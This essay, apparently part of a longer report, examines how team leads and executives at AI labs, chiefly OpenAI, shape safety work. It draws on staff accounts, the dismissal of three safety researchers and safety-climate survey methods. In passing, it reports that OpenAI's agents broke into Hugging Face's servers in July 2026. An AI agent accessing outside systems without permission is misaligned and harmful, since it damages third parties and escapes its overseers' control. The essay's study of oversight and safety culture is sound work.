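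OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run with their most advanced models. Ideally, this would become a safety case, a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, but OpenAI calls that ideal aspirational. If safety cases become a firm requirement, a research manager could no longer continue such a run just because nobody had objected. The manager's team might still write much of the argument and would know best which evidence was weak.

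OpenAI's merger of safety and research under one executive in July 2026 had less predictable effects. One person now settles some conflicts between the two functions, so a research manager may find it harder to play one senior executive off against another. The manager's daily control over tasks and deadlines may not have changed. The merger presumably makes that executive's priorities more important. An executive who takes safety seriously can build it into research plans from the start, but fewer peers can object if the executive mostly wants faster progress.

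Some of OpenAI's newer channels let staff bypass their manager. According to 日本時事新聞, any employee can nominate an incident for public disclosure, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements about whether to publish it. The company also looks for incidents itself. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes independent evaluations by four outside organizations, under protocols that include discussions with employees.

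A team lead therefore has no formal power to keep an incident quiet, but still assigns the researcher's work and probably has a say in the next review. A researcher who has seen a colleague lose a good project after reporting a problem may decide not to nominate any incidents. Nominating one will probably be much easier for a researcher whose lead has reported problems without being asked.

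## What AI lab staff report about their managers and executives

The main public evidence on how team leads react when somebody reports an incident is what current and former staff have written. OpenAI's published rules describe only how the company should handle an incident. Most of the staff accounts concern OpenAI, and most are about executives or the company as a whole rather than a direct manager.

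### A product engineer's year at OpenAI

Calvin French-Owen joined OpenAI in May 2024, helped launch its coding agent, Codex, and left about a year later. In *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025), he describes both managers and executives, mostly favorably.

He described research at OpenAI as largely bottom-up. When he arrived and asked about the plan for the next quarter, colleagues told him there wasn't one, although the company later made one. The team that would do the work usually made the technical decisions. The lead of the Codex project told him to think of each researcher as a "mini-executive".

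A manager of mini-executives presumably has less control over their daily work than a factory supervisor has over a crew's. A researcher with that much freedom could test a model thoroughly without asking anyone. But French-Owen also noticed that most research got done because a problem interested someone, and that problems considered boring or solved probably didn't get worked on. Running the same safety test on a fifth version of a model could easily fall into that category, so someone with authority may have to assign it.

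French-Owen thought good research managers had enormous influence but were in short supply. The best ones saw how separate research efforts fitted together and combined them in a larger training run. The engineering managers he knew on ChatGPT were mostly hands-off. They hired good people and tried to set them up to succeed.

OpenAI's executives were closer to staff than one might expect in a company of more than 3,000 people. They regularly joined discussions on Slack, the messaging service the company used for nearly everything. An executive on Slack can reply directly to a researcher several ranks down, and everyone else in the channel can see which message got the reply. In the Saskatchewan surveys, by contrast, chief executives seemed to influence mainly their inner circle. If executives at AI labs commonly join staff discussions in this way, they may depend less on team leads to pass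 on their priorities than a manufacturer's executives do.

Some teams worked at full speed all the time, while others kept a steadier pace. The Codex team took seven weeks to get from its first lines of code to a public launch, and French-Owen worked until 11 or midnight most nights. OpenAI had already set a goal of launching a coding agent in 2025, so the company and the team wanted the same thing. His account is about speed and teamwork, and it gives little idea of what the leads would have done if a safety test had threatened the launch date.

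He did think that outsiders underestimated OpenAI's work on safety. Many people worked on it, and they focused more on practical risks such as abuse and self-harm than on the possibility of an AI seeking power. His account covers one year, spent mostly on a product team, and predates the pauses and reorganization of 2026.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 produced more detailed testimony about what the company allowed. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff around the start of the month. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had helped investigate the July incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager.

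OpenAI called the matter a breach of trust. It said the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company also told NPR that all three had violated its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, but it did not publish the details (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

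Korbak, Wang and Balesni answered with *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a four-page letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. They say they acted "within the working norms of the time" and deny leaking information to the press. They worry that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak.

Each also separately described the reasons they had heard. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face incident with another research group. He said the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him. The only reason anyone gave, he said, was how he had communicated with METR, and nobody put it in writing. Balesni said the company objected that he talked too much to outside safety organizations. He took this as a hint that he had leaked company secrets, which he denies. Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed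 an executive's email.

The two sides disagree most directly about how clear the rules were. OpenAI refers to clear policies, while Korbak and colleagues say that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that the company was developing its internal policies as it went along. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a clear policy against sharing sensitive information can still leave open what an evaluator needs to see in the first investigation of its kind. Somebody then has to decide, and Zohar and Luria's theory suggests it would be a supervisor.

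### Did a manager approve?

The letter does not establish that any manager approved the conduct that OpenAI objected to. It does describe several kinds of permission:

| Employee | Conduct in dispute | Permission described in the letter | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | He was the technical contact, and tried to follow the policies as they stood | Whether a manager approved what he told METR |
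| Balesni | How much he talked to outside safety organizations | He checked in with his reporting line, discussed the work with board members and top executives, and understood that senior people supported it | What his managers answered, and whether anyone approved particular disclosures |
| Wang | Opening a sensitive email to an executive | She had permission to access the inbox for recruiting | Whether OpenAI accepts that she opened the email by accident and had asked IT to remove her access |

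Balesni's case comes closest to approval by a manager, but a manager who hears regularly about a project may not know about a particular document. Executives could also support talks with other companies without agreeing to everything Balesni told those companies. Balesni says he removed sensitive details before sharing material, which suggests that he made at least some of the decisions about what to share himself.

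The letter is the three employees' account, written after they had lost their jobs. OpenAI also has an interest in how people see the dismissals, and it may have legal or privacy reasons for withholding details. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's former chief futurist, left in July. According to 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), he argued that safety researchers should not have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets, but that the kind of information the three had supposedly mishandled matters a great deal. An outsider can't judge whether dismissal was reasonable without knowing what kind of information it was.

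### What colleagues can learn from the dispute

Suppose an outside evaluator asks a researcher at OpenAI for a record of a model's behavior, and the researcher's team lead says people have always shared such records. That answer may have been enough before the dismissals, but afterward the researcher would have good reason to ask whether the company would accept it.

If OpenAI's account is right, a written policy overrides a team's habits, even those its managers know about, whereas the three employees' account implies that staff can be fired for conduct the company accepted a month earlier. Colleagues who don't know which account is true will probably allow for the second possibility, because they could lose their jobs if they guess wrong. The dismissals could therefore make people more cautious about outside evaluators whichever side is right.

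That caution has mixed effects on safety. Keeping secrets helps protect a powerful model from theft, so a strict information policy may be a safety measure. But outside evaluators can find problems the company has missed, and they need staff who will talk to them. A researcher who asks for written permission before every conversation makes the evaluation harder.

The dismissals suggest that people above the team can abruptly overrule its norms. A team lead's daily approval matters much less to a researcher who thinks it won't keep them from being fired.

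Team leads still strongly influence what happens next. One may get written permission for the team's contacts with METR and tell everyone to carry on. Another may tell the team to avoid METR altogether, and a third may never mention the dismissals, leaving people to rely on rumors. Their teams would then have different norms for working with evaluators, although all were reacting to the same decision.

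After the dismissals, OpenAI expressed support for outside evaluation. According to NPR, a research leader told staff in a memo that the company strongly agreed with the three employees' recommendations and did not dismiss people for raising concerns. One recommendation was to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations. A detailed rule would leave less to each team lead's judgment. Staff will judge the memo partly by how OpenAI treats the next employee who works closely with an evaluator.

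Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI dismissed in 2024, had earlier made the same argument about norms, saying that the conversations with outsiders that the company objected to were within its normal practice.

### Resigning over the pace of launches

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in early October after three and a half years there and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic. 爱范儿 reports that he had led the drafting of the current *Preparedness Framework* and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of advanced models.

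Robinson complained that OpenAI went from one launch to the next too fast to take the care he thought necessary, but he did not blame his colleagues. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, quotes him as calling them smart and hardworking people who "try to make good choices". In Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), which quotes him at greater length, he says that he and his colleagues were so busy sprinting that they seldom had time to consider big changes, let alone make them.

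If Robinson is right, good team leads are not enough. A lead may want to spend a month improving how the team tests models but not have the time because the next launch is already scheduled. Robinson also wrote that he had never met a colleague who had worked on keeping airplanes or nuclear reactors safe. Hiring such people would presumably also require a decision above the team, especially if it meant creating new positions.

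OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. The company had canceled GPT-6.1 Astra days before Robinson's essay appeared, which gives the reply some support. But the cancellation doesn't refute Robinson, because executives can stop a launch that has failed its tests and still leave teams too little time between the launches that go ahead.

Jan Leike made a similar complaint in 2024, when he resigned as OpenAI's head of alignment. He wrote that safety had lost ground to products over the previous years (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Leike was a research manager himself, so this was a manager's view of priorities above him. Fortune (2024) reported that Mira Murati, then a senior executive, often had to settle arguments between safety researchers and the commercial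 team, so team leads evidently could not resolve them among themselves. OpenAI has since changed many of its leaders and procedures, so these accounts are not evidence about the company in late 2026.

Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) describes a week in February when at least four prominent people announced they were leaving OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. One of them, Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, warned in a two-page letter that "the world is in peril". Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, later accused the companies of "gambling with our lives". These warnings are about companies or the state of the world, so they give little basis for judging how a team lead at Anthropic or xAI responds to a delayed test.

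### A petition that executives also signed

Employees also put pressure on the industry together. In July 2026, 1,171 people at AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. Korbak and colleagues say that Wang coined the term "pacing" and that 394 OpenAI employees signed, which would be about a third of the signatories. If OpenAI still had the roughly 3,000 employees that French-Owen mentioned in 2025, those 394 would be about 13% of its staff, but the company has probably grown since then, so the share is probably smaller.

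Senior leaders and managers signed the petition, as well as more junior staff. The signatories include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and two of OpenAI's most senior researchers, Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen. Some research managers also signed, including Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, and Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment and risk. OpenAI and Anthropic both officially endorsed the petition, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026).

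A researcher at either company could therefore sign without contradicting its senior executives. Support from so many employees may have encouraged executives to endorse the petition, or the executives' names may have reassured employees that signing was safe. The list of names can't show which happened, since either could have produced it.

The petition also asked relatively little of the signatories' own managers. It did not call for an immediate pause, and it attributed the difficulty of slowing down to competition between companies and countries. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, added a comment that no one involved was willing to stop alone. On this view, even a chief executive is under outside pressure. Someone who holds this view may well sign the petition and still cut a test short to meet a deadline.

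### Earlier interviews with ethics staff

Interview studies can include people who have not resigned or quarreled with their employers. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova and colleagues (2021) interviewed people in industry who work on responsible AI, which includes making AI systems fair and accountable. The work often depended on individual initiative, and companies' usual performance measures captured it poorly.

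Ali and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, studied staff whose job was to bring ethics into product development at technology companies. They found three main obstacles. Product launches took priority, ethics was hard to express in the metrics companies rewarded, and frequent reorganizations broke up the working relationships ethics staff relied on. People who raised ethical problems often took considerable personal risk.

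Ethics staff have to persuade the product manager who asks them to wait until after the launch, but someone higher up usually decides that launches and usage figures count in that manager's review. Replacing the manager would do little if the successor had the same targets.

The comparison with AI labs has limits. Many of these ethics staff worked on existing products and had to influence teams they did not belong to. A safety researcher at an AI lab may have a team lead who also works on safety, and would then have the team's support. Someone who trains models for a product launch is in a position more like the product manager's.

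### Whose accounts become public

Sorted by level, the public accounts are lopsided:

| Account | Direct managers and colleagues | Executives or the company |
|---|---|---|
| French-Owen | Credits research and engineering managers | Credits executives with close involvement |
| Korbak and colleagues | Say Balesni kept his managers informed | Blame the company for abrupt dismissals and unclear rules |
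| Robinson | Praises colleagues | Blames the pace of launches and the culture |
| Leike | No specific complaint | Blames the company for favoring products |

If departing staff publicly blame executives more often than team leads, the reason may be that executives cause most of the trouble and team leads are mostly allies. The same pattern could also arise if both caused trouble equally often. In an invented example, 100 people leave a lab over safety, 50 because of an executive and 50 because of their team lead. If 40% of the first group publish their reasons and only 4% of the second do, the public will see 20 complaints about executives and 2 about team leads.

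It is plausible that complaints about executives become public more often than complaints about frontline managers. Journalists and readers know who Sam Altman is, but a complaint about an unknown manager of six people is hardly news. Accusing that manager by name could also seem cruel, bring legal trouble or lose the writer a reference. Someone with a poor team lead can often solve the problem by moving to another team, without writing a public letter.

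People who leave also differ from those who stay. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, told Fortune (2024) that about 16 of roughly 30 people working on the safety of very advanced AI remained, and that others had been "individually giving up". If the most worried people leave first, their public statements will make the company look worse than it seems to most staff. An internal survey taken after they left would also show better results than one taken before, even if no manager had changed.

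Money can make employees more or less willing to speak. 爱范儿 quotes an online commenter who wanted everyone who resigns on grounds of conscience to disclose how much company stock they own and have sold. An employee who has sold a lot of stock has less to lose financially by speaking freely, while one whose savings depend on the company's success has a reason to keep quiet or write something kind. Robinson disclosed that he had hired a public relations firm but said the decision to speak was his own.

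The largest gap in these accounts concerns capability staff, who make models more powerful. Most of the critical accounts come from people whose job was safety, so their team leads had little reason to treat safety work as a distraction. A capability team's lead faces a sharper conflict between safety and speed whenever a test delays a training run. French-Owen comes closest to describing capability work, but he worked on a product and enjoyed the pace. A researcher whose manager quietly discourages extra tests might not see it as a safety problem, and would then have no reason to write about it.

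## Measuring the two levels separately in an AI lab

A staff survey could reach people who rarely write about their managers in public, including those who work on making models more powerful. But its results would be hard to interpret if staff could not tell the two levels of management apart, and workers elsewhere often rate both levels similarly. In the two later rounds of Tucker's Saskatchewan surveys, individuals' ratings of top management and of their supervisor correlated at 0.71 and 0.72. Among whole organizations, the correlation ranged from 0.72 to 0.85, depending on which rounds he analyzed.

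At a correlation of 0.72, the two ratings share about half of their variation (0.72² = 0.52), so asking about both is still worthwhile, but the survey has to be larger. To estimate each rating's separate effect as precisely as if the two were uncorrelated, researchers need about 2.1 times as many people (1 ÷ (1 − 0.72²)). At a correlation of 0.85, they need about 3.6 times as many organizations.

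### Why the ratings are so similar

Executives and supervisors may really be alike, since executives who care about safety may choose and reward supervisors who do too. If so, their ratings should stay related even when different people supply them. A lab could test this by asking a randomly chosen half of each team about the executives and the other half about the team lead. When Mayer and colleagues split departments this way in their study of ethical leadership, the coefficient relating the two levels halved.

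General mood could also explain why the two safety ratings are similar, because someone who is happy at work may rate every manager generously. Tucker asked employees how engaged they were and whether they were thinking of leaving. If we hold both answers constant, using the correlations he published for 2013–14, the correlation between the two safety ratings falls only from 0.71 to about 0.63. Mood therefore seems to explain little of the similarity, at least as far as a few survey questions can measure it.

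Some people also avoid the ends of a rating scale, and others tick the same column all the way down. These habits should nearly cancel out when ratings are averaged across an organization, which in 2013–14 had 190 respondents on average. Yet the correlation between organizations' average ratings of executives and of supervisors was 0.85, so something shared across whole workforces probably contributed a lot. It could be real agreement between executives and supervisors, or a circumstance such as dangerous work or recent layoffs that affected both ratings.

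Staff who never see the executives may guess their priorities from what the team lead says. A survey can check this by asking people whether they have seen an executive make a decision about safety priorities, heard about one from the executive, or heard about one from their lead. It should also let them answer "I don't know". Tucker found that office workers chose "neither agree nor disagree" more often than other employees, which pulled their organizations' scores toward the middle. Some of them may have chosen it because they had no opinion.

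Some evidence suggests that employees distinguish the two levels. In Saskatchewan in 2013–14, senior managers' ratings of the chief executive correlated more strongly with employees' ratings of top management (0.63) than with employees' ratings of supervisors (0.45). If employees had confused the two levels completely, these correlations should have been about equal. Tucker's other comparisons showed the same pattern, although many of the same organizations took part in several of them.

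### What the questions should cover

Beus and colleagues removed unsuitable and duplicate questions from older questionnaires, then cut the remaining 133 to 30. These cover seven topics: the leader's commitment to safety, communication, training, co-workers' practices, equipment and working conditions, workers' involvement, and rewards. Answers on the seven topics were closely related, as one would expect if each reflects an overall impression of how much safety matters. Eight of the questions gave almost the same group scores as all 30 (a correlation of 0.99), so a lab could ask eight questions about each of three managers, or 24 in total.

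None of the 30 questions mentions senior executives, so the study does not show whether people can rate them separately from a supervisor.

Asking about more than the leader's attitude is still useful. In a study of 64 work groups at a petrochemical company, groups that rated their equipment and working conditions more highly tended to have fewer recorded incidents over the next six months (a correlation of −0.32). Ratings of the supervisor's commitment were more weakly correlated with incidents (−0.10). Some of that difference may be chance, but it suggests that a lab should also ask whether teams have enough computing power and working software for their safety tests.

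Beus and colleagues also found that the relationship between safety climate and the incidents people remembered from the previous six months was 1.85 times as strong for groups as for individuals. Averaging a group's answers removes some individual quirks, which could explain the difference. But it was not statistically significant, so the relationship may be equally strong for both.

Long questionnaires can lead people to answer carelessly. Beus and colleagues gave all 133 questions to 1,505 people recruited online and kept the answers of only 562. They discarded the rest because those people failed to disagree with at least three of five absurd statements, such as "My supervisor insists that we vandalize company property." Lab staff who care about the results may pay more attention, but they are also busy.

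### Sample questions for an AI lab

The survey first has to define safety. One researcher may think of a chatbot that encourages self-harm, another of a stolen model, and a third of an AI system that escapes human control. A manager could take one of these risks very seriously and ignore the others.

Some questions should have the same wording for every manager, so that the scores are comparable. For example, staff could rate how far they agree that the senior executives, their research manager and their project lead "would rather delay a training run than skip a safety evaluation". Other questions should concern what each manager controls. In these examples, the research manager writes performance reviews and the project lead sets daily tasks:

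| Conflict | "Our senior executives …" | "My research manager …" | "My project lead …" |
|---|---|---|---|
| An evaluation would delay a training run | "change the company's schedule to allow for it" | "defends the delay to people above us" | "lets us finish before the run starts" |
| A test gives a strange result just before a launch | "want to know before they approve the launch" | "reports it upward even if it is unwelcome" | "gives someone time to investigate it" |
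| Safety tests and a promising experiment need the same computing power | "provide enough for the safety tests" | "protects our share for safety tests" | "runs the safety tests first" |
| Someone spends a month on tests that find nothing wrong | "promote people who do this work well" | "gives credit for it in reviews" | "treats it as time well spent" |

Each survey statement should make only one claim, and that claim should be about safety. Beus and colleagues rejected a question about whether management was well informed about safety problems and also acted quickly on them, because a worker might agree with only half of it. They also dropped "My supervisor checks on my work very carefully", since a strict supervisor may not care about safety. For the same reason, a question about how closely a project lead reviews code would be a poor measure of the lead's concern for safety.

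### Staff with two bosses

The survey can first ask who writes the respondent's performance reviews and who sets their daily tasks, then use those people's names or titles in the later questions. If one person does both, the respondent can skip the duplicate questions.

The analysis groups each respondent both by research manager and by project. If people on the same project agree about safety even when they have different research managers, their priorities probably come from the project lead or from each other. If people with the same research manager agree even when they work on different projects, the manager probably matters more.

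A cross-classified model, which estimates the effects of project and research manager together, can separate the two only if the groups don't match exactly. If everyone on each project has the same research manager and each manager has only one project, no statistical method can separate the manager's influence from the project lead's.

### How reliable a team average is

The reliability of a team average is the share of the variation between such averages that reflects real differences between teams, rather than the quirks of the people who happened to answer. It depends on ICC(1) and on the number of people per team, k:

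Reliability = k × ICC(1) ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ICC(1))

With eight people per team and an ICC(1) of 0.17, the figure Zohar and Luria reported for work groups, the reliability of a team average is 1.36 ÷ 2.19, or about 0.62. So nearly two-fifths of the variation between team averages would be noise. Beus and colleagues found a similar reliability of 0.65, with smaller groups but a higher ICC(1).

Zohar and Luria's other published figures imply an ICC(1) of about 0.29 instead, which would make a big difference to a lab planning a survey:

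| People who answer in each team | Reliability if ICC(1) is 0.17 | Reliability if ICC(1) is 0.29 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| 12 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

Measurement error in the survey also makes relationships harder to detect. Suppose the true correlation between a team's safety climate and the share of tests it completes is 0.40. If the survey's reliability is 0.62, the observed correlation would be about 0.40 × √0.62, or 0.31, even if the lab measured test completion perfectly. The lab would need roughly 75 teams to have an 80% chance of detecting that correlation, compared with 47 if the survey had no measurement error.

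Scores with a reliability of 0.62 may be good enough for studying many teams together, but they are a poor basis for judging one team lead. If a lab used the scores in managers' reviews, leads would also have a reason to pressure their teams to give favorable answers.

### Teams too small for anonymity

A researcher on a team of five may doubt, perhaps correctly, that a survey is anonymous. Tucker did not give organizations separate results for any location with fewer than 10 respondents. Under that rule, many AI teams would never get their own score.

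Even a minimum group size of 10 does not always keep a smaller group's ratings private. Suppose a department of 14 averages 3.5 and the lab also publishes an average of 4.0 for a team of 10 within it. The department's ratings add up to 49 and the team's to 40, so a manager can work out that the other four people averaged 9 ÷ 4, or 2.25. To prevent this, the lab would have to withhold either the team's score or the department's.

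AIWI, a nonprofit that works to protect AI employees who raise concerns, makes every question optional in its anonymous survey of lab staff, including the one about which company they work for. That makes sense for people afraid of their employer, but nobody can calculate a team average without knowing which respondents are on the same team.

As a compromise, an outside research group could collect the answers and hold the team codes. The group could tell the lab how much teams differ and whether the differences predict anything, without revealing any small team's score. Staff would have to trust the group, and the lab would have to accept not knowing which team gave the worst ratings.

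### Outcomes from outside the survey

A survey that asks people about both their managers and their own team's conduct will probably find a strong relationship between the two. When Beus and colleagues did this, the correlation between safety climate and safe behavior was 0.80 among work groups, so high that they called the two empirically indistinguishable. At the petrochemical company, by contrast, safety climate correlated at only −0.18 with the incidents the company recorded over the next six months. Incidents depend partly on luck and on what people report, so the true relationship may be stronger than −0.18, but 0.80 is clearly too high to accept as a reliable estimate.

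An AI lab has records that could serve as outcomes. It could survey staff in January and then examine the records from February to July:

| Outcome | Source | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Share of planned evaluations finished before the launch decision | Dated test logs | A team can score well by planning few evaluations |
| Share of strange results that someone investigated properly | A sample judged by reviewers who have not seen the survey scores | Reviewers need to understand the research |
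| Number of required tests that executives agreed to waive | Approval records | It may reflect the executives more than the team |

The number of safety concerns that staff report is harder to interpret. A team that reports many concerns may have a lot of problems, or it may have a lead who wants to hear about them.

Researchers comparing team leads should account for how much time each team had. If one team finishes 9 of 12 evaluations in thirty days and another finishes 6 of 12 in ten days, the second may have the more safety-minded lead. But researchers should not adjust for time when they estimate the executives' total influence, because setting the launch date may be one of the main ways executives affect testing.

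### Too few companies to compare

Measuring executives' influence by comparing labs is much harder. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine leading AI companies. Suppose researchers surveyed all nine and found a correlation of 0.50 between ratings of the executives and the share of evaluations completed. With only nine companies, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.25 to 0.87, so the true relationship could be strong, absent or negative.

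Surveying thousands more people at each company would hardly help, because each company still has only one set of senior executives. The companies also differ in their finances, models and legal obligations, any of which could affect testing. Tucker considered 31 organizations a relatively small sample and thought 50 or more would be better for following organizations over time.

Following researchers who change teams within a lab may be more informative, because their team lead changes but the senior executives usually stay the same. Suppose 40 researchers move to leads with better safety scores, and the share of strange results they write up rises from 40% to 55%. If it rises from 40% to 45% among similar colleagues who stay, the move may account for the other 10 percentage points. The comparison is fairer if a reorganization moved the researchers, because people who choose to move may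 already have wanted to work more carefully. Their new tasks and teammates could also explain part of the change.

A change of executive is the reverse case, since the executive leaves while many team leads stay. Ratings of top management in Saskatchewan were very stable from one year to the next (a correlation of 0.84), so a sudden shift after a new executive arrived would stand out. But Tucker listed how long a new leader takes to improve safety culture as an open question, so a single survey three months later could miss the effect. A new executive may also arrive after a scandal or bring a new strategy, and researchers cannot separate these influences using a single case.

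Labs could learn more from a new policy if they introduced it in stages. Suppose executives decide that no large training run may start until certain evaluations are complete. They could randomly choose 20 of 40 teams to follow the rule from March, have the others start in June, and survey all of them in February, May and August. Comparing the two groups in May would show what the rule had achieved so far. It would be harder to tell whether the rule worked through the team leads, because the leads who enforced it well might also differ in other ways. Delaying the rule for half the teams would also be hard to defend if the risk were urgent.

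All of these methods need a survey taken before the change. A lab that starts measuring only after an incident has no reliable way to find out what its staff thought beforehand.

### What labs have published

No AI lab or outside body appears to have published a survey of lab staff with separate questions about their direct managers and senior executives. Labs may well have asked such questions privately, since companies often survey their employees.

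AIWI's survey comes closest to measuring the two levels separately. AIWI developed it with Coventry University, and it is open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It asks what concerns people could raise, what stops them from speaking up and how companies evaluate the concerns they receive. AIWI plans to publish a report but will not compare or rank companies. The results could show whether fear of a manager is a common barrier, but they are unlikely to show how safety priorities differ between teams.

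The Future of Life Institute grades AI companies in a safety index, but it sends its questionnaire to the companies rather than their staff. Five of the nine companies answered the latest one. The institute also considers whether employees feel able to report safety concerns, which it judges from leaders' behavior, past incidents and outside evidence. It acknowledges that its approach may undervalue safety culture because culture is hard to measure.

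In a broader survey of people who work on AI, *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked more than 4,000 AI researchers about their attitudes to issues raised by the technology. However, a researcher's worries about AI do not show what happens when a test threatens that person's deadline. A planned survey of engineers may come closer. According to the University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI*, it will follow up earlier findings on how workplace conditions keep engineers from acting on ethical concerns.
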